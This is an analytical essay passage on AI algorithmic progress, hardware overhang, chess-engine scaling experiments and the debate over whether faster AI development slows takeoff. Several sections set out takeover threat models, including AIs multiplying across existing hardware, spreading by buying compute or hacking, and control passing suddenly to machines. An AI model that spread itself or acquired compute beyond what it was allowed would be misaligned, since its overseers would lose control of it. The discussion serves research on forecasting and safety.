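A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient. The published results fit the idea that the largest advances need scale, but the new experiments support it only weakly. Neither compute-dependent method reached a gain of 1, so both reduced efficiency less in the larger model, but neither improved it. The figures are also somewhat inconsistent, because both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. The "independent" advances became less useful in the larger model, where three of them combined gave a gain of 1.8, compared with 3.5 in the smaller one. The experiments covered only two model sizes, each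 trained for about a twelfth of the usual number of steps, which is too little to establish a trend.

If some efficiency gains depend on scale, AGI's arrival date falls between those the two models give. In the substitution example, cutting the growth of compute from fourfold to twofold a year delayed AGI only from 5.6 years to 7.7, because efficiency kept growing threefold a year. But if 88 per cent of the growth in efficiency, in log terms, came from using known algorithms at larger scale, efficiency growth would also slow, to about 1.85 times a year. AGI would then take 10.6 years, compared with 13.3 in the strict model.

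### What it costs to discover an algorithm

An algorithm that helps only on large machines may still take little compute to invent. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated the computing resources used to develop 36 innovations from the main stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each, he added up the compute in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

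The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight graphics processors. A single H100 could repeat all of them in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute, typically because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without a full training run. Some of these still need a large machine briefly. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory across many chips, took almost no FLOP but used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

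Barnett asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under strict limits on compute. About half would have been possible if nobody could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. A limit of eight H100 GPUs gives a similar result. Both estimates probably overstate the effect of a limit, since researchers with less compute would have planned smaller experiments or run them for longer.

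However, among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP. That is only a five-hundredth of what xAI, now SpaceXAI, used to train Grok 4 in 2025, and compute for frontier training has been growing faster than compute for developing innovations.

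Barnett counted only successful, published experiments, so these numbers leave out failed attempts and later tests on larger models, which may have used most of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, which suggests that large laboratories consider them worth the compute. The sample also excludes secret methods and everything developers do after the main stage of training, such as teaching a model to reason through problems.

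Half of the innovations is not necessarily half of the progress. If Gundlach's team is right, a few changes produced most of the gain, so the share of progress depends on which innovations are in that half. The transformer would have fit easily within both limits. The Chinchilla correction would not have, at least as DeepMind made it, because DeepMind trained more than 400 models and then a final one that took about 6×10^23 FLOP. But Gundlach and colleagues note that later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of his models and partly to avoidable choices, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. More careful work on modest hardware might have been enough to find the correction.

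Researchers also have to find out whether an idea works, and small tests can mislead them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, a method that makes small models worse may help large ones, but researchers who run only small tests will discard it.

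Sometimes a method cannot work until models are good enough. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so a model that never gets one right has nothing to learn from. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because ordinary training had made them good enough to earn some reward. On this account, the basic idea was decades old, and the delay came from the models, which needed data and chips to improve.

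Sanderson's co-author Henry Josephson writes in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Their joint paper makes a weaker claim. Sanderson and colleagues say that their classes describe where the benefits of an advance appear, and that researchers may often first find compute-dependent methods in small experiments. The transformer's small compute budget supports the paper's more cautious wording, although "large" is relative, and eight graphics processors were a powerful machine in 2017.

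This distinction helps explain an apparent disagreement about policy. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, whereas Gundlach's team expects that they might slow it substantially. Barnett counts the ideas researchers could still have, while Gundlach's team measures how much those ideas help. Under a tight limit, researchers might well invent the next transformer but gain very little from it. Conversely, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) takes scale dependence as moderate evidence that restricting algorithmic research would achieve little if compute kept growing, because developers could continue to gain from algorithms they already had.

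### The hardware lottery

Existing chips also influence which ideas researchers pursue. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out the essential training method, backpropagation, by the 1980s and applied it to image-recognition networks by 1989. Neural networks did not dominate the field until about 2012, after researchers had learned to train them on video-game graphics processors. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did a comparable task with only a few machines that had graphics processors.

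For two decades the algorithm was ahead of the hardware, as we would expect if AGI needs a large technology stack. But most researchers did not think neural networks needed only better chips, and many thought they were a dead end. A forecaster listing AI's missing inputs in 2000 could easily have included "a better algorithm", even though the algorithm already existed.

Transformers suit chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel better than LSTMs do, because a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order. FlashAttention fits the hardware even more closely by exploiting the difference between a graphics processor's small, fast memory and its large, slow memory. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 to 320 minutes. Its compute-equivalent gain was still 1,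 because it doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

Gundlach's comparison also counts arithmetic operations rather than time, so the transformer's better use of parallel chips does not directly explain its steeper curve. The lottery may still have had an indirect effect. Once the transformer had won, researchers spent years learning to tune it and largely stopped working on LSTMs, so part of the measured gap could reflect that difference in effort.

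Hooker's argument makes it harder to forecast AGI from a single list of requirements. How much algorithmic progress is needed depends on the chips available, and chip designers increasingly build for already popular algorithms. An AGI method that suits a different kind of chip could therefore go unnoticed or untested for years, even as computing power in general became abundant.

### Fast gains at a fixed level of ability

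Several estimates show that the compute needed to reach a given ability has fallen quickly. One might expect it to fall slowly if algorithms depended on scale as heavily as Gundlach's reconstruction implies.

| Source | What it estimates | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Main stage of training, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small models | 2.1 | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Best models at release, on many benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
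| Epoch AI | One researcher's overall guess, all training | 10 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 or about 60, depending on the averaging | 2–200 around an overall guess of 20 |

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability. They then assumed that

ability = k × log(compute) + b

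where k is how much ability a developer gets from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. In models at the frontier, b rose by about 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The result depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only from twelve models in three families of Meta's Llama. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and an annual gain of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and an annual gain of 20. The gain is larger when k is lower because, if compute contributes less to ability, algorithms must have contributed more. They could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. The equation also keeps k the same for every algorithm, whereas the main finding of Gundlach's team is that a better algorithm can make the line steeper. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and say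 they lacked the data to test it.

A simpler method produced the highest estimates. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher tracked over time the least compute any model had needed to reach each of several ability levels. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was nearly 60-fold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used roughly a tenth of the training compute of the company's much larger Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it.

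The estimates for separate levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest came from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using enormous compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, but nobody had improved the algorithms that much in a week. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that such a spread showed the method was unreliable. He first blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B for the high results, but withdrew that explanation after Scher removed both models and got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median of 16-fold.

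Shah also objected that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer models often reason at length before they answer, so some of the computation has moved from training to inference. He still agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate of how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. When he and Scher forecast that decline for one DeepSeek model over the following year, Shah's central figure implied a factor of about 13 and Scher's a factor of 20.

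The estimates in the table differ partly because they cover different things. Gundlach's figure covers the main stage of training up to 2023 and measures how well models predict text. Scher's covers later years, includes reasoning models, and measures performance on tasks that developers were targeting. Neither estimate shows how much a developer could have improved on the best models with a fixed stock of chips.

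Catching up is easier than leading, because developers can use the leader's model to train later ones. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the ability of Google's language model BERT and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. But BERT had to be trained first, so the two models together took 103 per cent of the original compute. The fastest gains in the table may therefore depend on somebody having already built the bigger hardware. Scher deliberately includes distilled models because he wants to know how quickly abilities spread, and for that question it does not matter who trained the first model.

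Better data may explain much of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared model designs from GPT-2 to the much later OLMo-2. They also compared datasets, from a 2019 collection of Reddit-recommended web pages to a large, carefully filtered collection from 2025. In their small experiments, data made more difference than design, although they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. Epoch AI also gives data much of the credit, partly because models had recently improved during a year when training compute grew little.

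Some improvements in training data need more hardware than others. Developers can filter web pages with a small model, and in principle they could have done so years earlier. But to train on text or worked solutions written by a stronger model, they first need that model and the chips to train it.

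## Hardware overhang and how it has been measured

A hardware overhang, or compute overhang, is the surplus computing power that exists when hardware arrives before the methods that can make use of it. An overhang could make takeoff faster, because AGI could spread across existing machines before anyone built new factories or power stations. Neural networks developed in the opposite order, since researchers had the basic training method decades before they had hardware that made it useful.

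### Three meanings of the term

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a wiki entry by a group that studies the future of AI, defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them arrives. The hardware can be in use already, as long as its owners can switch it to running the new software. Without an overhang, the necessary hardware is still expensive when the software arrives, and the first powerful AIs stay rare for a time. This kind of surplus can be described as a late-method overhang.

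Training-cluster overhang has a different cause. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained an AGI already has enough chips to run a great many copies. This would be true even if AGI arrived as soon as the hardware was sufficient.

Pause overhang is the hardware that accumulates while rules or agreements restrict training. If governments banned more capable AI for five years and chipmakers carried on as before, developers could start much larger training runs as soon as the ban ended. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, suggests a similar but broader definition, in which an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, whatever had held them back.

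That post reports that the author's friends gave several answers when asked what the term meant. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argues that this concept is useless, since very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. One reader replied that it still matters how likely researchers are to find such a method soon. Much of the disagreement about overhang is about that likelihood, which nobody can measure directly.

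### From Shulman and Sandberg to Bostrom

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined an argument that several AI researchers and commentators had made from hardware trends. It holds that cheap computers will exceed the human brain's processing power within a few decades and that the software will follow within about two more decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

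Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their conference talk, identifies the step from hardware to software as the doubtful one. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg suggests that AI may depend on rare insights that researchers have to reach one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably could not match 1,000 people working for ten.

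As in Sandberg's later model of brain emulation, the outcome depends on whether hardware or software is ready last. If hardware is last, the first human-level AI leaves little computing power for copies, and its growth depends on the supply of new chips. If software is last, developers can run many copies, or faster or larger versions, almost immediately. People who are optimistic about software should therefore expect an early and gradual takeoff, and people who are pessimistic about it should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently expect a late but gradual takeoff.

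Salamon and Bostrom (2011) used the idea in *The Intelligence Explosion* to argue briefly for rapid takeoff. They argue that once somebody has written the software, making another AI only requires copying it, so the number of AIs can grow to fill the available hardware. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser expanded this argument into a book chapter in 2012. In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom described "computing overhang" as one of two reasons, along with recursive self-improvement, why control could pass suddenly from humans to machines. They imagined AIs soon outnumbering people and perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster.

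Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes hardware in a more general model of takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Cheap, plentiful hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project can grow by several orders of magnitude just by buying more. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise at the same time, and concluded that a takeoff lasting minutes to years was more likely than one lasting decades.

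A participant in the reading group objected that developers would already have used the extra hardware. More computing can partly replace good software, so it would be odd for a project to reach human level while ignoring a cheap way to improve its system. Another participant suggested that weaker programs might be unable to use the hardware at all, but conceded that the sudden appearance of that ability would then need explaining. The objection is persuasive if chips and algorithms can replace each other, as in the substitution model, but much weaker if AGI needs a particular insight that no amount of computing can replace.

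After GPT-3 was released in 2020, Andy Jones worried in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that developers could already build systems orders of magnitude more powerful, and that GPT-3 would set off projects 100 times larger. Grok 4, five years later, did take about 1,700 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, but much of that increase came from new chips and data centres rather than a surplus that already existed in 2020.

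### The size of a late-method surplus

In the example used for the strict model, compute grows fourfold a year and reaches the required 10,000-fold increase after 6.6 years. Suppose now that AGI also needs an insight that nobody has until year 12. In the meantime, compute continues to grow:

surplus = 4^12 / 10,000 ≈ 1,700

If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the surplus is g^(T_method − T_hardware), where T_method is when the method arrives and T_hardware is when the hardware first becomes sufficient. There is a surplus only if the method arrives after the hardware, and each further year of delay multiplies it by g.

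| Year the method arrives | Surplus if compute grows 4 times a year | Surplus if compute grows 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | None |
| 8 | 6.6 times | None |
| 10 | 105 times | None |
| 12 | 1,678 times | None |
| 14 | 26,844 times | 1.6 times |

The column for slower growth shows how takeoff could be both late and smooth. If the method arrives in year 12 but compute grows only twofold a year, hardware isn't sufficient for AGI until year 13.3, and developers then have no spare compute. Sandberg's argument assumes that computers keep improving quickly while researchers are stuck, which may not be true if chipmakers reach physical or financial limits.

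These numbers cover only physical compute. If algorithms also become three times more efficient each year, and AGI needs only a 100-fold improvement, they will be about 5,300 times more efficient than necessary by year 12. In the extreme case, that would multiply the 1,700-fold surplus by 5,300. But efficiency gains on older methods might not carry over to the new one, which might even start out very inefficient because nobody had spent time tuning it.

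### Copies from a training cluster

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), a forum post, uses Llama 3 70B to estimate the surplus compute available after training. Meta trained this 70-billion-parameter model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100 chips. One H100 running the model can generate about 2,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, per second. If each copy needs to generate 40 tokens per second, one chip can run 50 copies and the whole cluster can run 1.2 million.

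The size of the model makes little difference to this result. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running takes about two. A cluster that trains a model on D tokens in t seconds could therefore generate roughly 3D/t tokens a second if it ran the model instead. If each copy produces s tokens a second,

copies ≈ 3D / (t × s)

Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If each copy generates 40 tokens a second, the formula gives about 1.2 million copies if training takes 11 days and 145,000 if it takes 90. Both numbers are probably somewhat high, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training.

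The formula also shows that the overhang depends on the kind of AGI. One reader of the forum post noted that developers tend to train larger models on more data, which increases D and therefore the number of copies. An AGI that learned as much as a person from as little text would have a much smaller D, so its training-cluster overhang could be modest. Its late-method overhang might still be very large, because companies already own far more chips than such an AGI would need.

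AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the near future of AI, gives a larger estimate. It forecasts that by the end of 2027, a leading company could use 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to 50 million copies at human speed. The forecast assumes specialised chips and large gains in algorithmic efficiency during 2027, so it is much more speculative than the calculation for Llama 3.

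If the method for AGI arrived late, the surplus compute would allow even more copies. If AGI had the same ratio of training compute to running compute as Llama 3 in the 11-day case, a 1,700-fold surplus would be enough to run about two billion copies.

### What a surplus buys

Extra copies of a model help most with work that divides easily, such as checking millions of programs for security flaws. A developer can also train one copy on a new skill and send the update to all the others, which is an advantage over human workers. But identical copies may share blind spots. Some readers of the 2024 forum post doubted that many copies of a model add up to a much more intelligent one, since a large company can do more work than one employee without being much cleverer. Another pointed out that the world already has eight billion people, so a million or so more minds would need some other advantage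 to change it radically.

A surplus can also make each copy faster, but only up to a point. A language model usually generates each token from the ones before it, so extra chips cannot produce a long chain of reasoning all at once. The forum post cites a specialised chip that generates 300 tokens a second for a single copy, 7.5 times the speed in the post's main estimate. Faster thinking also does not shorten other delays. If a tenth of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks 50 times faster can finish the project only about 8.5 times faster.

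The third use is to train a larger successor. With 1,700 times the necessary compute, a developer could attempt a far bigger model without buying more chips. The training run would still take time, and the developer would need enough good data and confidence that the method would work at the larger size.

The surplus hardware may also belong to someone else. Salamon and Bostrom expected AIs to spread through purchases of computing power until another copy was worth less than it cost to run, or by other means such as hacking. If they spread through purchases, the growth of the AI population depends partly on prices and on whether the hardware's owners agree to sell.

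### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess is one of the few fields in which researchers can measure an overhang after the fact, because many old programs still run and Elo ratings put players on a common scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent.

In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which had 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke (2020) asked in *Measuring hardware overhang* how much hardware a modern program would have needed to do the same. He took Stockfish 8, a free chess engine from 2016, and limited the number of positions it could search to imitate slower computers. He then had it play about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and a range of older engines.

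Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on a processor running 68 million instructions a second. Intel's 486-DX4, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, ran 70 million. Hippke concluded that with better software, an ordinary computer could have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. At its largest, the overhang was slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

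He revised the dates in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021). Instead of converting instructions per second into chess performance, he used measurements of how many positions Stockfish 8 could search on old processors. Its date for reaching Kasparov's level moved from 1994 to 1997, while desktop engines of the period reached that level only around 2006. The gap was still about ten years. Some of his measurements show how the engine's strength changed with the size of its search:

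| Positions searched per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

Cutting the search from 17.5 million positions to 1.1 million, a factor of 16, lowered the engine's rating by only 97 points. The same proportional cut from 68,000 to 4,300 lowered it by 899. Chess engines therefore have a lot of computing to spare on fast computers but not on very slow ones. Hippke likewise found that the overhang shrank on computers from the 386 era, around the late 1980s.

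The dates are less certain than the shape of the curve, so ten years is a rough figure. By interpolation, Kasparov's level takes about 85,000 positions a move. A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200 positions a second in one of the benchmarks Hippke cites, so it would have needed about 14 seconds to search that many. The 1997 match allowed about three minutes per move on average, so an even older computer might have been enough. But ratings from games between computers may not match human ratings exactly, and Hippke did not reproduce the limited memory of old machines.

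### An old chess program on modern computers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2021 how much of the progress in chess engines came from adapting them to bigger computers. An improvement that helps only when an engine can search millions of positions would have been of little use in 1997, so researchers who measured it on a modern machine would overestimate the overhang that existed then. Christiano wanted to compare the strength of an old and a new engine at many search sizes, with the amounts of memory typical of each period.

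Hippke's first attempt to measure hardware overhang, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021), failed. He ran Rebel 6, one of the strongest engines of the 1990s, on a modern computer against a current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This showed that faster hardware had not closed the gap between the engines, but the size of the gap could not be estimated without any wins or draws.

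Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play equally well. Over the same period, good processors costing less than $1,000 became only about eight times faster at running Stockfish. An eightfold increase in compute gave Stockfish 3 another 189 Elo points, which was 30 to 50 per cent of the rating gap between the two versions, depending on which rating list he used. He attributed the rest to better algorithms.

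The compute figures give a similar split. Hardware improved effective compute 8-fold and software improved it 32-fold, for a combined gain of 256-fold. On a logarithmic scale, hardware contributed 37.5 per cent of that gain. But Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

This comparison only partly answers Christiano's question, because it measures the newer software's advantage on modern processors. Stockfish 13 also evaluates positions with a small neural network, which might have been less useful on an old computer. The curve for Stockfish 8 is more informative. Stockfish 8's advantage shrank on the slowest machines, so some of the progress probably depended on faster computers. But the advantage was still large on mid-1990s desktop computers, so adaptation to hardware cannot explain all of the progress.

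Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran a similar comparison in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). A SAT solver looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula, and engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. Fichte and colleagues ran modern solvers on a computer about 20 years old, and solvers of about the same age on a modern computer. The new software on the old machine did slightly better, which suggests that algorithms had contributed slightly more than hardware. This makes it less likely that Hippke's result is peculiar to chess, although both fields have clear rules and a program can check its own answers.

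### Running a program and inventing it

Neither experiment shows that anyone could have created the modern programs on the old computers. Hippke explained in a discussion of his results that Stockfish's developers test changes by having versions of the engine play thousands of fast games against each other. A programmer in 1994 with a single desktop computer could have run the finished engine but could not have repeated the testing that produced it, so only someone who already had the software could have used the ten-year overhang.

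Creating a program takes more compute than running it, and the difference is even larger for neural networks because training takes so much. Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, a neural network engine, which reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium. Stockfish 8 needed only about half as much compute for the same rating. He found that neural engines generally lost more strength on slow processors, and some networks would not have run on old machines at all.

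Some existing hardware has too little memory to run large models, even slowly. Older 32-bit processors, for example, can use at most four gigabytes. Many neural networks also rely on graphics processors or other specialised chips. If AGI needs a type of chip that few companies have, most of the world's existing hardware will be of little use to it, and the overhang will be smaller than estimates based on total computing power.

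Chess programs may therefore be a poor guide to late-method overhang in AGI. If a laboratory discovers a method but still has to train a large model, the overhang depends on whether existing clusters can train the model as well as run it. The surplus becomes available after training, as in the Llama example. But the chess results are more relevant if the missing method is a compact program that learns quickly, much as Steven Byrnes expects.

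### The search for examples of pause overhang

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looks for historical cases in which an outside event held back a technology while its main input kept improving. It draws on 21 case studies and a 135-entry database, several hundred graphs in all. A clear example would show steady progress, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the earlier trend.

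The land speed record was the closest match to a hardware overhang. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and apart from a new record in 1947, speeds improved little until 1963. Meanwhile, military engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put jet engines in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, although it did not quite return to the pre-war trend. Few people had tried to break the record by then, so the jump may partly reflect how little money went into the sport.

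Optical cables showed the expected pattern even more clearly, but progress paused because of technical problems with the cables themselves. The next generation needed three changes to work together, and progress resumed once engineers had made them. The pause is a poor precedent for a ban on AI training, but it resembles late-method overhang, in which progress also stops because researchers have not solved a problem.

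AI Impacts concludes that rapid catch-up is uncommon after a pause imposed from outside, and attributes this partly to reduced demand for the technology's inputs. Jet engines kept improving without demand from racing cars because aircraft manufacturers wanted them. But AI companies are among the largest customers for advanced chips, so a ban on training could also slow chip development.

Epoch AI's growth rates illustrate how much the effect of a five-year ban could depend on chip spending. If the computing power of new AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a year's production would be nearly 100 times greater after the ban. If spending stayed constant and only computing power per dollar improved, by 1.49 times a year, the increase would be about 7-fold. A fall in spending could reduce it further. The historical search is limited evidence against pause overhang, because governments rarely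 ban a technology for a few years and then lift the ban completely. But it gives little reason to treat a large jump as the default.

### Whether chips stand idle in 2026

Microsoft says demand exceeds supply, so the best AI chips seem to be in heavy use. There is little sign of the huge amounts of cheap, available computing power that Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined.

But there can be an overhang even when all the hardware is in use, because AI Impacts' definition includes hardware that its owners could divert to AGI. A company that developed AGI could take chips from its chatbots or outbid other cloud customers. High demand would make this more expensive, but if AGI were worth much more than the existing uses, the company could still get a lot of computing power within weeks.

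Whether there is a late-method overhang depends on how much computation the unknown method needs. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith guessed that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match the human brain at its tasks, given the right software. His plausible range ran from 10^13 to 10^17. The central guess roughly equals the peak speed of one H100, so Colossus 2 could run on the order of a million such minds. The overhang would already be very large if researchers could also train the software on existing machines, but there is none yet if AGI needs a training run that no existing cluster can perform.

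Training-cluster overhang is easier to confirm, because a company that finishes training a large language model today can run many copies of it on the same chips. The surplus is less abrupt than it sounds, though, because companies already run earlier models on a huge scale. The first copies of an AGI would probably replace slightly weaker systems that were already doing some of the same work.

There is also some room for larger training runs. Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days, so a nine-month run, roughly the longest that makes economic sense, could be nearly 30 times larger. That is only about two years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year, and unpublished runs have probably used some of that room already. To use the rest, SpaceXAI would have to give most of the site to one model for nine months, leaving far less computing power there for customers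 and experiments.

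## Whether building hardware sooner makes takeoff slower

If surplus hardware can make takeoff sudden, developers could avoid a surplus by building the most capable AI they can at every stage. The best systems would then always need a large share of the world's computing power. AGI would arrive sooner, but its growth would have to wait for new chips.

### The argument for using up the surplus

OpenAI made this argument in February 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest path was short timelines and a slow takeoff, with AGI arriving soon and then improving gradually. They expected shorter timelines to make coordination easier and to lead to "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would give people more time to adapt and to work on safety through experiments. OpenAI also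 planned to release increasingly powerful systems in stages, so that institutions could adjust while the stakes were still fairly low.

Hadshar and Lintz (2023) tried to write the strongest version of the case in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. Neither worked at OpenAI, and neither fully accepts the argument. In outline, it has five premises:

1. *A surplus of hardware makes takeoff faster or more abrupt.*
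2. *The surplus is smaller now than it will be later.* Better computing technology or a sudden increase in investment could enlarge it. So could a rule that limits training while chips accumulate.
3. *Developers can use up the surplus by advancing AI now.*
4. *Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.* Researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, and governments could respond to problems they had already seen.
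5. *People can get through a slow takeoff safely even if it starts soon.* Hadshar and Lintz say they understand this part least well, because it depends on how hard it is to make AI do what its designers intend.

One commenter on their post estimated how much a six-month pause would delay AGI, assuming that it stops only work on algorithms and that better hardware and better algorithms contribute equally to progress. When the pause ended, developers could use six months of hardware improvements at once, so AGI would arrive three months late rather than six. People would have six more months with today's AI, but three fewer with the more powerful AI that comes before AGI.

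On these assumptions, the pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter guessed that, for safety research, a month during takeoff is worth ten times as much as a month before it, in which case the pause would lose five times as much as it gained. Neither commenter offered evidence for the ratio, although the decision whether to pause depends on it.

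### Better algorithms can create a new surplus

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page called *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, they point out that an AI that needs much of the world's computing power might still be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and that a thousand faster, smarter AIs could soon follow. They see plenty of room for AI to become more efficient, because a person runs on about as much power as a large light bulb.

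The possibility of better algorithms is a serious problem for the premise that developers can use up the surplus of computing power. If a new algorithm needs a thousandth of the computing power, a data centre that was fully occupied suddenly has a thousand times what it needs for the same work. Large models may use up the surplus under current methods, but that wouldn't prevent a big enough discovery from creating a new one.

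The chips that trained the AI would also still be free to run copies of it, although an early start reduces their number.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have an objection that does not depend on hardware. Nobody knows how to make AIs reliably care about what their designers want, and building more capable AIs as early as possible does not solve that problem. They call the idea that it would "practically a non sequitur" and argue that the necessary research must proceed in steps that take time. Altman would presumably reply that OpenAI's best safety work came from its most capable models. Both sides could be right about different parts of the research, since some experiments need a powerful model and some theoretical work does not.

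### Using chips and making more of them

Even if the argument for using up the surplus works, it does not support building more hardware. In the earlier example of a late-method overhang, compute grew fourfold a year, and a method that arrived in year 8 left a 6.6-fold surplus. If new factories raised growth to sixfold a year and the method still arrived in year 8, the surplus would be 168-fold. Finding the method a year and a half earlier, with growth still fourfold a year, would leave almost no surplus.

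If hardware is the last input to arrive, more factories bring AGI sooner without creating the surplus of chips that would build up if the method came last. But the same factories can produce more chips each year after AGI arrives, so the number of AIs can grow faster. Whether hardware or the method comes last, extra factories seem more likely to speed up takeoff than to slow it down.

This became a practical question in February 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion from investors, including the United Arab Emirates, to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (Obsolete, 2024) that the plan would enlarge the overhang Altman had warned about a year earlier. He calculated that even one per cent of the sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making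 equipment.

Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise $7 trillion. He later added, in the LessWrong discussion of *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions*, that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares think Altman's building programme proves that his concern about overhang was an excuse. The plan is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement, but his motives don't affect whether the original argument was sound.

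The argument also omits the effect of AI progress on demand for chips. Better AI attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for new data centres. Developers who use up one surplus may therefore encourage the industry to build another.

### The exchange between Zoellner and Byrnes

In the LessWrong discussion, Logan Zoellner argued that Altman's plan made a slow takeoff more likely. He expected a gradual takeoff to include large economic effects before AGI, and therefore trillions of dollars of investment in hardware. He also argued that if an overhang of unused computing power is dangerous, so is an "advanced fab" or nanotechnology overhang, in which AGI suddenly exploits possibilities that people have neglected. "Pushing all of the tech-tree ahead" would then make the world safer, because it would leave the first AGI less to exploit.

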